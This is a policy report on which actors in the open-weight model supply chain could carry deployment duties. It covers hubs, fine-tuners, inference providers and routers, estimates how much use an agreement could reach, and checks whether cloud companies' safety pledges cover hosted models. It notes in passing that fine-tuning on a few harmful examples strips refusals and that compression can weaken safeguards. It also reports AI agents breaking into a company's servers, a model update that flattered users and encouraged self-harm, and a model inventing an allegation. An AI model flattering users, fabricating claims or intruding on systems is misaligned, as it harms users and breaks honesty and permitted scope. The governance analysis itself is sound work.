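# Binding the hosts, inference providers and fine-tuners of open-weight AI models

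## Who handles an open-weight model after its release

An AI model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that hold what the model has learned. A company that runs a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send in requests and get answers back. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and code, which is why *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) avoids the looser label "open source". The developer that first publishes the weights is called the releaser.

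Open weights let researchers examine a model directly, and let an organisation with sensitive records process them on its own premises. Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, used open-weight models to investigate after OpenAI agents broke into its servers. The guardrails on leading closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

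A deployment obligation is a duty about how a company offers a model and what people do with it, such as screening users, monitoring for misuse, filtering requests and outputs, withdrawing access or reporting incidents. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is not a deployment obligation, because the releaser can finish it before publication. One company can carry both kinds of duty for a closed model, but when a model is open-weight it is not obvious who would carry the deployment obligations. The question is whether the companies and individuals who handle the model after its release could do so.

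### What the releaser gives up

Every request to a closed model reaches the developer's servers through an account the developer issued. The request typically passes through a safety classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks prohibited content, and leaves a record. This is how Anthropic could ban and report accounts after it found people using its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News.

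The file that a releaser publishes contains none of that machinery. Whoever downloads the weights loads them on another machine, which has no accounts, classifier or log unless the new operator builds them. The effects of the model's training to refuse harmful requests remain in the weights, but they are fragile. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo them, and well-meant fine-tuning (further training on new data) can weaken them by accident.

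Developers also lose the ability to recall a model once they release its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

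The releaser keeps some weaker powers. It can close its own download page or release a safer successor, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* counts both as ways to slow a model's spread, though neither reverses the release. It can also sue under its licence. Its best opportunities to act come before it publishes the weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes stages such as monitored access and hosted fine-tuning, followed by the weights once the evidence supports releasing them. The Chinese developer Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, released GLM-5.3 in similar stages, first to vetted security partners for testing, then more broadly, and finally as open weights.

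### From the hub to the user's own machine

Take a copy of gpt-oss-120b. Seven kinds of actor may handle it after OpenAI, though few copies meet all seven and the order varies.

A released model starts on a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai that stores and distributes models. The hub has a record of who uploaded a file and how often people download it. It can refuse an upload, and it can gate a model, which means making people identify themselves, accept terms or get approval before they download. Hubs usually don't gate models. Hugging Face lets anyone download most of its models without an account, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. Enforcement at a hub depends on logins, so it works better on uploaders than on downloaders, according to the Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation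 Model Value Chain*. Taking a model down deletes the hub's copy, but copies people have already downloaded still work.

A format converter then repackages the weights so that they run on other hardware. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of the local model runner llama.cpp, points out that weights are useless without a loadable format, conversion scripts and a program to run them. Converters often also compress the model to reduce the computing power it needs. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) summarises joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which warns that compression can weaken built-in protections while leaving performance intact. The converter can refuse to convert a model and can delete its own files, but it doesn't learn who runs them or why.

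The fine-tuner trains the model further to make a derivative model. This can be a guardrail-removed model, one that no longer refuses harmful requests. The fine-tuner knows the training data and the purpose, which may be unknown to everyone who handles the model later, and can choose not to publish. After publication, the fine-tuner, like the original releaser, cannot see who uses the model or recall it. Few people need the skill to remove safeguards, because a single competent team can do it and re-release the result for people who could not, as Tse and colleagues observe.

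An inference provider runs the model on its own servers and sells access to the outputs. Because requests pass through those servers, the provider has most of the control that the developer lost by releasing the weights. It can identify customers, log and filter requests, close accounts, or stop serving the model. How much it knows about the model depends on the arrangement. Microsoft has announced two arrangements for its cloud. One gives customers access to open models that Microsoft has chosen to offer, and the other is a "bring-your-own" service for weights that customers have trained or fine-tuned elsewhere. In the second case, the host may know little about what the model can do. A cloud company that only rents out servers has even less information, since it knows the customer's name and bill but normally can't see the prompts.

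A router such as OpenRouter may sit between the customer and the provider, passing requests to many inference providers through one interface. The router holds its own customer accounts and handles each request, so it can refuse a customer or drop a model from its list. It can also make it harder for a provider to identify the customer, since the provider may know only that the router sent the request.

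The application developer builds the model into a product such as a chatbot or coding tool. The developer sees what users do in it, decides which data and tools the model can reach, and can swap the model for another.

The last actor is the local user, who runs the weights on hardware they control. No one else sees the prompts or can interrupt the work. The size of the largest open-weight models offers some protection against misuse for now. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to concentrate among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise.

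Companies often fill several of these roles at once, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes. Hugging Face, for example, both distributes models and runs them. Nvidia, which releases the open-weight Nemotron models, has now bought Hugging Face. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) connects the purchase with new questions about the hub's content policy. An agreement would therefore work better if it attached each duty to a role rather than to a list of named companies.

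Set against the actors, the five duties fall out like this:

| Actor | Screen users | Monitor use | Filter requests and outputs | Withdraw the model | Report incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releaser, after publication | Only customers of its own service | Public forums and complaints | Can supply a classifier that others may switch off | Its own copies | Yes, from outside reports |
| Model hub | Uploaders; downloaders only under gating | Download counts and complaints | Only if it also runs the model | Its own copy | Yes, from outside reports |
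| Format converter | Only by gating its files | No | No | Its own files | Faults in the files |
| Fine-tuner | Only by gating its derivative | No | Can strengthen or strip the model's refusals | Its own derivative | Faults and complaints |
| Inference provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | For all its customers | Yes, from its logs |
| Router | Yes | Requests it passes on | Yes | Its own listing | Yes, from its logs |
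| Application developer | Yes | Inside the product | Yes | Inside the product | Yes |
| Local user | Nobody to screen | Own use only | Optional | Own copy | By choice |

Only the inference provider, the router and the application developer can perform all five, because only they handle other people's requests as they arrive. However, an inference provider's customer is often another company, so a know-your-customer check (verifying a customer's identity before service begins) may identify the firm that built a chatbot but not the person typing into it. Monitoring also requires inspecting customers' traffic, and the Partnership on AI notes that this conflicts with privacy but does not resolve the conflict.

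### The Partnership on AI's division of duties

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, made an early attempt to divide up this work. In April 2024 it held a workshop with GitHub, the code-hosting company, and Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) turned the results into guidance that July. GitHub had a stake in the outcome, since the guidance's chart of the chain lists it among the hubs. The Partnership had written its 2023 deployment guidance for the developers who train models. In November 2024 it extended that document, the *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), to hosting services, application developers and "model adapters", a group that covers fine-tuners and format converters.

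The guidance lists fifteen measures under three headings: prevent, detect and respond. Each has at least one primary actor, and many have a secondary actor who should support the work. Model developers are primary actors for twelve measures, application developers for six and hosting services for five. Adapters have a light role, even though they include the makers of guardrail-removed models. They share the primary role with application developers for one measure, safeguards fitted to a particular use, and are secondary actors for seven others, including incident reporting and the recall of models.

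Hosting services get the duties closest to a deployment obligation. They should moderate the models they host, take incident reports, act against users who break the rules, decide when to stop hosting a model, and publish transparency reports. The guidance also raises the possibility of reviewing a model's documentation before upload, but with reservations, because the review would be awkward for developers who constantly revise their models and might turn a neutral platform into a publisher.

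The guidance leaves gaps for someone drafting an agreement. It puts hubs and inference providers under one heading, although it states that a host can monitor a model it runs but not one that a user has downloaded. It assigns monitoring first to the original developer, who can do little more than read forums after publication. It does not mention routers, and its fifteen measures do not include a know-your-customer check. Two years later, Tse and colleagues wrote that identity checks and usage monitoring must move to distribution platforms and deployers, which they call the main remaining levers.

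### Responsibility follows control

The guidance assigns duties without giving a general rule for assigning them. Dries Buytaert (2026), who founded the website-building software Drupal, proposes one in *Responsibility follows control*. He argues that open weights "unbundle" control, and that each actor should answer for the decisions it could have made differently. He uses Drupal as his model case. Anyone can copy the software and run a fraudulent site on it, and the site's owner is responsible for the fraud. But the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles reported security flaws, because it makes those decisions.

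Buytaert would apply the same rule before any harm occurs. He once wanted something like a drug regulator for software but now prefers the comparison with cars. Manufacturers certify that vehicles meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and bars need a licence that they can lose. In many American states, a bar can also be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bar is the closest analogue to a model host because it could have refused to serve the customer, even though it neither made the drink nor drove the car.

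Buytaert himself would assign hosts less responsibility than that comparison would allow. Distributors would answer for a model's provenance and the integrity of its files, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He doesn't list inference providers separately, but applying his rule to the table would give them one of the largest shares of responsibility and move monitoring from the releaser to whoever runs the model.

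Basing duties on control is difficult because hosts partly choose how much control they have. A hub that allows anonymous downloads has given up the means to screen anyone, and if duties depended only on the control an actor exercises, the most careless host would have the fewest. Buytaert partly answers this by counting the access restrictions that a repository "provides or enforces" among the things it controls. On that reading, a hub is responsible for the restrictions it could have put in place. Someone then has to decide how many restrictions are reasonable, and restrictions have drawbacks. Clubic notes that reserving publication for verified members would make it harder for independent researchers and hobbyists to take part.

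Users whom nobody can reach are a harder problem. Buytaert accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting a release, because publication may be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control. He would still block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools already do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than just move access elsewhere. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, though he thought one would eventually appear. His second condition is as hard to meet for duties on hosts as for bans on release. Refusing a customer achieves little if they can go to another host or run the same weights at home. Much of the case for binding hosts depends on how far users prefer cloud versions to local ones, which the Partnership on AI called unclear.

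### Pledge, contract and law

If a hub learns that it is hosting a model with its guardrails removed and leaves it up, the consequences depend on the instrument that created the hub's duty.

A voluntary pledge is a public promise that companies in different countries can all sign quickly, without waiting for a legislature. The Partnership on AI's guidance, which is written in terms of "should" and "could", could be used to draft one. A signatory that ignores the pledge risks embarrassment and perhaps expulsion, but these penalties don't apply to hubs that never signed.

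A contract is a set of promises that the parties can enforce against each other in court. Contracts already govern the chain: the releaser's licence, the hub's terms for uploaders and the cloud's terms for customers. If the hub in the example had promised a releaser to take such models down, the releaser could sue or end the arrangement. Contracts generally bind only those who enter them, so drafters use a flow-down clause, which obliges each recipient to impose the same restrictions on the next. But Tse and colleagues report that use restrictions do not reliably survive when people re-upload derivatives. The Partnership on AI adds that usually only the rights-holder or its delegate can enforce a licence, which takes money that nobody has set aside.

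A law binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agree to it, and a regulator or court can penalise a breach. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a fine-tuner can acquire legal duties. According to Tse and colleagues' summary, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "provider" if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But laws take years to pass and are hard to enforce against an anonymous uploader abroad.

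Pledges, contracts and laws can also be combined. A pledge can commit its signatories to put the same takedown clause in their customer contracts, and a law can require hosts that refused to sign to include it too.

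## Estimating how much use an agreement with hosts could reach

A pledge, contract or law covers only the hosts that sign it or fall under it. If most people run a model on their own machines, or if the busiest hosts aren't covered, the duties will have little effect however they are worded. Drafters should therefore estimate coverage first. Even a rough estimate shows which companies the agreement must include to be effective.

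The estimate multiplies three shares:

*reach = hosted share × signatories' share of hosted use × share of users who do not move away*

The hosted share is the fraction of all open-weight use that runs on an inference provider's servers. The second share is the fraction of that hosted use that signatories serve. Some of their users will leave because of the new duties, either for a host outside the agreement or for local inference. The third share is the fraction who stay, including those who switch from one signatory to another.

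The estimate can also change a great deal depending on the unit used to measure use. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, analysed the records of the router OpenRouter. In the week of 13 April 2026, open-weight models accounted for 48.4% of its tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) but only 15.3% of its customers' spending. An agreement aimed at misuse should probably count users, because someone looking for help with a weapon may send a few dozen requests, while a coding agent uses millions of tokens on harmless work.

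### What download counts can show

Downloads are the fullest public record of what people do with open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a paper submitted anonymously to the journal TMLR, covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Those models are fewer than half of the 1.88 million on the site, but they account for 97.6% of downloads. The 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week account for 49.6% of all downloads.

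Because downloads were so concentrated, a hub could have covered half of them by reviewing fewer than 3,000 models by hand. Nearly all of the other half was spread over about 848,000 models, too many to review that way.

Download counts are much weaker evidence of the hosted share, because an inference provider can download a model once and serve it to a million customers, and a hobbyist can download ten models and use none of them. Hugging Face removes many repeats by counting at most one download per user, per model, per day, but some downloads are automatic. For example, the serving program vLLM downloads an old model called OPT-125M during routine testing. Many downloads also have little to do with misuse. Among the most popular models, 23% of downloads in 2025 were of models that classify text or turn it into numbers for search, compared with about 20% for text generators and 23% for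 image generators.

### Memory separates large models from small ones

Hardware gives a better idea of who can run a model at home. The weights have to be in memory while the model runs, and their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Compression reduces the bits per parameter but loses some precision.

| Parameters | Example | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
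|---|---|---|---|
| 406 million | Median Hugging Face download, 2025 | 0.8 GB | 0.2 GB |
| 7 billion | A small chat model | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 20.8 billion | Mean Hugging Face download, 2025 | 42 GB | 10 GB |
| 120 billion | Roughly gpt-oss-120b | 240 GB | 60 GB |
| 1 trillion | Kimi K2 | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

These figures leave out the working memory that a long conversation needs. A laptop with 16 GB of memory can hold the 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. According to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, this made llama.cpp, the local model runner, practical when Georgi Gerganov wrote it in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary processors. A trillion-parameter model needs about 500 GB even at 4 bits, far more than a laptop or gaming PC has.

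Many of the largest models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the weights for each token. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token. This design saves a lot of arithmetic but no storage, because the next token may need different weights.

It also makes slow local use possible. At 4 bits per weight, a computer has to read about 16 GB of Kimi K2's weights to produce each token. If the whole model fits in memory that can move 100 GB a second, the computer can produce at most six tokens a second. If it has to read those weights from a drive at 5 GB a second, each token takes about three seconds. A patient individual might accept that wait, but a business serving customers could not.

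The share of use that goes through hosts depends heavily on the size of the model, because few individuals will run a trillion-parameter model themselves, while anyone with a recent laptop can run a small one. An agreement that covers both should have a separate estimate for each. The estimate for the largest models could be lower because the well-resourced actors whom Tse and colleagues expect to misuse them are also the most able to buy the hardware. It could also fall over time if developers learn to fit the same abilities into smaller models, since some use that needs a host today could then move to laptops.

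### Counting people who run models themselves

Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative group of people about where they run open-weight models, so the evidence on local use is indirect.

Three groups that convert models into formats that are easier to run, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads in the data behind *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Many of their files are for desktop programs such as LM Studio, which suggests that local use is more than marginal. Download shares don't measure how many people run models locally or how often they do so.

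Downloads of the llama.cpp program itself are not a reliable count of users either. In *Open at the Edge*, versions for Nvidia chips made up 24.3% of the downloads and versions for Apple chips 8.7%, but these percentages only describe the mix of hardware. They probably also miss people who install Ollama or LM Studio, two popular programs that use llama.cpp to run models.

Internet scans provide actual counts, but only of servers left open to the internet, which are an unusual group. Ollama listens for requests on port 11434 and has no built-in password, so if its owner opens that port to the internet, anyone can find the server and use it. For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues tried the port on every public IPv4 address each day for a year and asked each server that answered which models it had. They found servers at 152,137 addresses over the year, with 10,473 on the first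 day and 16,059 on the last, 13 February 2026. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, reports a similar total of 175,000 hosts over 293 days, 23,000 of which generated most of the activity.

Neither total counts users, because addresses change and several people may use one server. More than a quarter of the addresses that Xu and colleagues found answered on only one day. More importantly, a standard Ollama installation accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so the scans miss ordinary laptop users. They also miss servers behind a firewall or on a different port, and other programs such as vLLM. The scans show that thousands of people run exposed servers, but not whether private local users number in the hundreds of thousands or the tens of millions.

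The scans are more useful for showing where "self-hosted" models run. Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 46.7% of what Xu and colleagues observed. Alibaba had the largest share, 9.8%, followed by Akamai at 7.7% and the German company Hetzner at 6.3%. Amazon was tenth at 1.9%, and neither Google nor Microsoft was in the top ten. If this pattern also holds for servers the scans can't detect, an agreement among the three hyperscalers would miss most of the people who rent a machine and run a model on it.

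These renters make the hosted share hard to define because they don't use an inference provider, but the company they rent from could be counted as a host. Counting it would raise the hosted share, but an agreement would have weaker reach over these users, since the company normally can't see their prompts. The estimate should list them separately.

The evidence from exposed servers also fits the argument about memory. The model Xu and colleagues saw most often was smollm2:135m, which has 135 million parameters and takes up 271 MB.

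### Local users still depend on a hub for files

People who run a model at home still have to get it from somewhere. *Open at the Edge* uses 7,681 accepted code changes to llama.cpp to show how often they get it from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's engineers helped write the script that converts models from the hub's format into the one llama.cpp reads, and they added the feature that lets llama.cpp download models directly from the hub. In February 2026, Hugging Face hired Gerganov and his core team.

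Model developers write little of the code that lets llama.cpp load their models. Across 69 model families, the typical developer contributed none. The core team made about a third of the changes that add this support, and volunteers with no known employer made most of another third. A new kind of model therefore becomes easy to run locally only after someone in this small group adds support for it.

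This gives a hub some influence over people whom no inference provider can see, but only when they download a model. The hub's control over llama.cpp is also limited, because the software's licence lets anyone make a version with a different default source. Hugging Face's signature would cover the main route to local use, but Ollama already has its own model library and would need to sign too.

A drafter can separately estimate an agreement's reach among people who run models locally by multiplying the share who download from signatory hubs by the share of those who wouldn't find the file elsewhere. The drafter should not add this figure to the reach through inference providers as if the two were equal, because providers can act on every request, while a hub can act only when someone downloads the file.

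### Which hosts would have to sign

Routers have the best public data on hosted use, and OpenRouter has published the most. But its figures cover only its own customers, so they omit large companies that buy directly from their cloud providers. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens and probably over-represents developers and other sophisticated users. *State of AI* (2026), which uses OpenRouter's own data, describes it as "a representative cross-section" of how people use models, but according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the data leans towards models that people can't easily get from another service.

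The 2026 figures show a rapid shift towards open-weight models on OpenRouter. Dawn reported in July that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was in the lead. The National Law Review put Chinese models at roughly 61% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2026.

These shares show who made the model, not who ran it. A request for a DeepSeek model counts toward DeepSeek's share whether it goes to DeepSeek's own servers or to an American company's. To draft an agreement with hosts, one needs each host's share of open-weight traffic, which none of these sources gives.

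They do give a sense of how many hosts there are. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that OpenRouter sends requests to more than 60 providers, though some of these serve closed models. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied AI Ping, a router run by their own company, in the last quarter of 2025. It listed 29 providers, 24 of which offered at least one DeepSeek model, so anyone refused by one of those 24 had 23 others to try.

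The number of hosts that would have to sign depends on how evenly traffic is spread among them. If those 24 hosts had equal shares, 20 would have to sign to cover 80% of DeepSeek use. If traffic were as concentrated among hosts as it was among models on AI Ping, where the five most popular families took 87.4% of the demand shown, five would be enough. Li and colleagues found that offering a model widely didn't guarantee that people used it, so the number for that router is probably closer to five than to 20.

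A router's operator could settle this without new research, because it knows which host answered each request. It could publish each host's share of requests without revealing any customer. An agreement's sponsors should ask for these figures before deciding whom to invite.

### Who would move away

The third share is the hardest to estimate because nobody can observe how users react to duties that don't exist yet, but there is some evidence on how readily users switch in general.

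On OpenRouter, the average account uses more than five models, and 70% of accounts use models from at least two developers. The applications that people build are less flexible, and only 35.8% used two or more models in the latest month that Borri and colleagues examined. A person can try another service in minutes, but a company with a working product may have to retest it after switching. The company has less to retest if it changes hosts but keeps the same open-weight model, so these figures may understate how easily it could leave a host.

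Customers' responses to price changes offer a closer comparison. Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng estimated from public data that when a host raised its price for an open-weight model by 1%, it lost slightly more than 1% of its use. Borri and colleagues repeated the analysis with OpenRouter's own records, comparing hosts of the same model on the same day, and found no statistically significant effect of price on use. This suggests that ordinary customers might tolerate a small nuisance such as an identity check. It is little evidence of what people do when a host has refused to serve them, since they have no reason to stay.

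In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep non-Americans off its two most powerful models, and Anthropic took both offline. Dawn quotes founders who began to see open-weight models as insurance against losing access. The fall in the big American developers' share covers the whole period from January, and customers were already moving to open-weight models to save money, so it doesn't show how many users left because of the shutdown.

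### Working the estimate

The table applies the formula to five cases. Every input is an assumption, chosen to show how the answer behaves.

| Case | Hosted share | Signatories' share | Share who stay | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Ordinary users, pessimistic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 18% |
| Ordinary users, optimistic | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 73% |
| Determined misusers | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 16% |
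| Determined misusers who avoid signatories | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |

In the first case, the three shares are all fairly high, but their product is only half of all use. A reasonable person could defend either of the two cases below it, which shows how little anyone knows at present.

Determined misusers have a lower hosted share because they have more reason to keep their prompts private, and fewer of them stay because they look for another host when refused. The 16% figure is probably too high, because it assumes that they start out spread across hosts like everyone else, and some would choose a host outside the agreement from the start. The last row allows for this.

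Evidence could narrow some of these inputs much more than others. Data from routers and the largest hosts could establish the signatories' share to within a few percentage points for the traffic they see. The hosted share is harder to estimate. Memory limits help with the largest models, but small ones would require a survey or usage data from programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. The share of customers who stay will remain a guess until some hosts adopt the duties. Sponsors could get an early estimate if a few hosts went first and a router recorded where their customers went.

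As more hosts sign, users who want to leave have fewer places to go, so the third share rises along with the second. If every host signed, users could leave only by running models locally. For the determined misusers in the table, reach would then rise from 16% towards 40%, but it could not go higher, because the other 60% never used a host and could be reached only through a duty on hubs.

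## Checking whether cloud companies' safety pledges cover the open models they host

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all publicly promised to test powerful AI models and hold back dangerous ones. If a company's promise covers only the models it builds, it does not extend an agreement's reach to other developers' open-weight models, even if many customers run them on the company's servers. Counting that company as a signatory would therefore overstate the agreement's reach over those models.

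To establish what a pledge covers, a drafter should first check whether it applies only to models the company develops or also to those it deploys for others. Three other questions matter only if a model is in scope: what capability triggers the duties, who must run the tests, and what the company must do when the model fails.

### Whose models the pledges cover

Sixteen companies, including all three hyperscalers, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, they promised to manage risks "when developing and deploying their frontier AI models and systems". The word "deploying" could cover hosting, but "their" makes this uncertain. A cloud company that sells access to a DeepSeek model is deploying it, but could reasonably say that the model is DeepSeek's rather than its own.

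The governments at the summit used broader wording. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, recognises the responsibility of "organizations developing and deploying frontier AI". This wording isn't limited to a company's own models, so it fits a cloud company that deploys another company's model. However, the declaration creates no specific duty and refers to the companies' commitments.

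Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the signatories also agreed to publish safety frameworks. The hyperscalers' frameworks apply narrowly, to the companies' own models. Amazon limits its promises to "frontier models developed by Amazon". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines frontier models as those with general capabilities that "near or exceed those of other Google models", where "other" implies that the model being tested is also Google's.

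Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says it "governs first party frontier model development", meaning Microsoft's own models. It also covers any model that falls under the frontier rules in laws such as the EU's AI Act, but those laws place their main duties on developers. The framework explicitly extends to another company's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, in which case Microsoft will assess the model.

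That threshold is very high. DeepSeek reported training the base model behind its R1 reasoning model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using a third as much computing power to train a model of the same size further would take about 4.9 trillion more tokens. In April 2025, Microsoft published a version of R1 that it had fine-tuned on roughly 460,000 examples. Even if each example had been 10,000 tokens long, one pass through them would total 4.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the amount that now triggers an assessment.

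The amount of computing power used for fine-tuning is also a poor guide to whether it has made a model less safe, since training on a few harmful examples can be enough to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Microsoft could therefore host a model whose guardrails had been removed without reaching the threshold, whether Microsoft or someone else had fine-tuned it.

The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign, as Stan reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Google is therefore the only hyperscaler that signed, and its obligation is only moral because the accord is voluntary.

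Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord as applying to companies "training and deploying frontier models". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* refers to companies that develop them. Neither description clearly includes a company that only hosts models. Google both develops and hosts models, but the accord's first requirement is to monitor models during training as well as deployment, which Google can't do for a model that DeepSeek trained. Google's signature therefore probably covers only Google's own models. It is similarly unclear whether the accord covers the models Nvidia hosts as the new owner of Hugging Face.

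### Triggers, testers and failed tests

The frameworks have much in common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares policies from twelve companies, including the three hyperscalers. The companies set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon, and commit to testing whether their models are approaching those thresholds. The table compares the pledges on the last three questions.

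| Pledge | What triggers the duties | Who tests | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | A general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones | The company | No development or deployment if it cannot mitigate severe risks |
| Amazon | Dangerous capability in weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research | Amazon, with outside specialists | No deployment until safeguards are adequate |
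| Microsoft | Strong results on general benchmarks, then a "high" or "critical" risk rating | Microsoft, with outsiders where it thinks fit | Mitigation, or a pause in development and deployment |
| Google | Dangerous capability in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research or evading oversight | Google, with outsiders where it thinks fit | No external deployment until an internal body accepts the remaining risk |
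| White House accord | A frontier model | The company, with an external auditor checking its controls | The company fixes the problem, overseen by a board committee |

Microsoft's and Amazon's thresholds differ enough that the same model could meet one but not the other. Suppose a model significantly improves a science graduate's chances of making a known chemical weapon, but the graduate would still usually fail. Microsoft would rate this model "high" risk and require further safeguards. Amazon's threshold is whether a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon, so the model might not reach it. If both companies applied their frameworks to hosted models without changing the thresholds, a model that Microsoft held back could still appear on Amazon's cloud.

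Amazon, Microsoft and Google also each judge their own test results. At Amazon, senior leaders approve the safeguards and decide whether to launch. At Microsoft, executives responsible for AI governance make the final decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's framework, welcomes its new, lower thresholds but criticises its reliance on internal judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that the frameworks of five developers, including Google DeepMind, "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority.

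The accord goes further by requiring an external auditor. At a meeting on 3 December 2026, the signatories agreed to hire one by the end of that month and to aim for a board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But the companies haven't agreed to use the same auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't specify a single testing method. An auditor could confirm that Google follows its own procedures without examining any open-weight model hosted on its cloud.

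Leaving hosted models out can also weaken the tests of a company's own models. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it can take into account whether a non-Google model with similar dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards is already public, since Google's model would then add less risk. Microsoft likewise considers how much its model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including open-weight models. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but a cloud company could host an open-weight model without testing it, then use that model's availability as a reason to accept more risk from its own. Freely downloadable weights would count in the comparison even if the company didn't host them, but hosting makes the model available to people who lack the hardware to run it.

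### What happened with DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Microsoft added it to its cloud catalogue nine days later. Microsoft announced that it had red-teamed the model (attacked it to find weaknesses) and carried out automated safety assessments and security reviews. So the company did some testing that its pledges didn't clearly require. But the announcement gave no results. A customer couldn't tell whether the tests covered help with biological weapons, or what result would have kept R1 out of the catalogue.

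Amazon made R1 available the next day. In its announcement, it pointed customers to its own filtering tool but left them to decide whether to add it. Microsoft turned on a content filter by default but let customers opt out.

Microsoft published the first version of its framework in February 2025, a few weeks after R1 was released. The current version still wouldn't require an assessment of R1 just because Microsoft hosts it. DeepSeek also wasn't among the original Seoul signatories or the twelve companies in METR's comparison, so neither DeepSeek nor Microsoft had clearly promised to test the model for the dangers these pledges address.

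A cloud company would have more evidence about GLM-5.3, a leading open-weight model of 2026, than about R1. GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, and outside partners tested the model before its full release. But the hyperscalers' frameworks don't require a host to ask for that evidence, or to check that the version it hosts behaves like the one the partners tested.

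Cloud companies have sometimes restricted models or the apps built on them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that the company had banned employees from using DeepSeek's app, citing the risks that data would go to China and that propaganda would influence the answers. Microsoft continued to host DeepSeek's R1 model on its own servers, where prompts don't go to DeepSeek. In November 2025, Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from its AI Studio website after a US senator complained that the model had invented a serious allegation about her. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API.

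These companies can clearly restrict access when they want to, but neither case involved a cloud company rejecting another developer's weights because of a dangerous-capability test. To do that, a hyperscaler would have to rely on its customer terms or general policies, because its frontier framework sets no standard that hosted models must meet.

### Should a host have to test someone else's model?

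There is a reasonable case for limiting these pledges to a company's own models. The developer can test a model while building it and change the training if it finds problems. Microsoft, for example, checks its most advanced models during initial training, at the end of it, after later training and before deployment. A host is involved only at the last of these stages. Requiring it to repeat the developer's tests might cost it a lot of money without revealing anything new.

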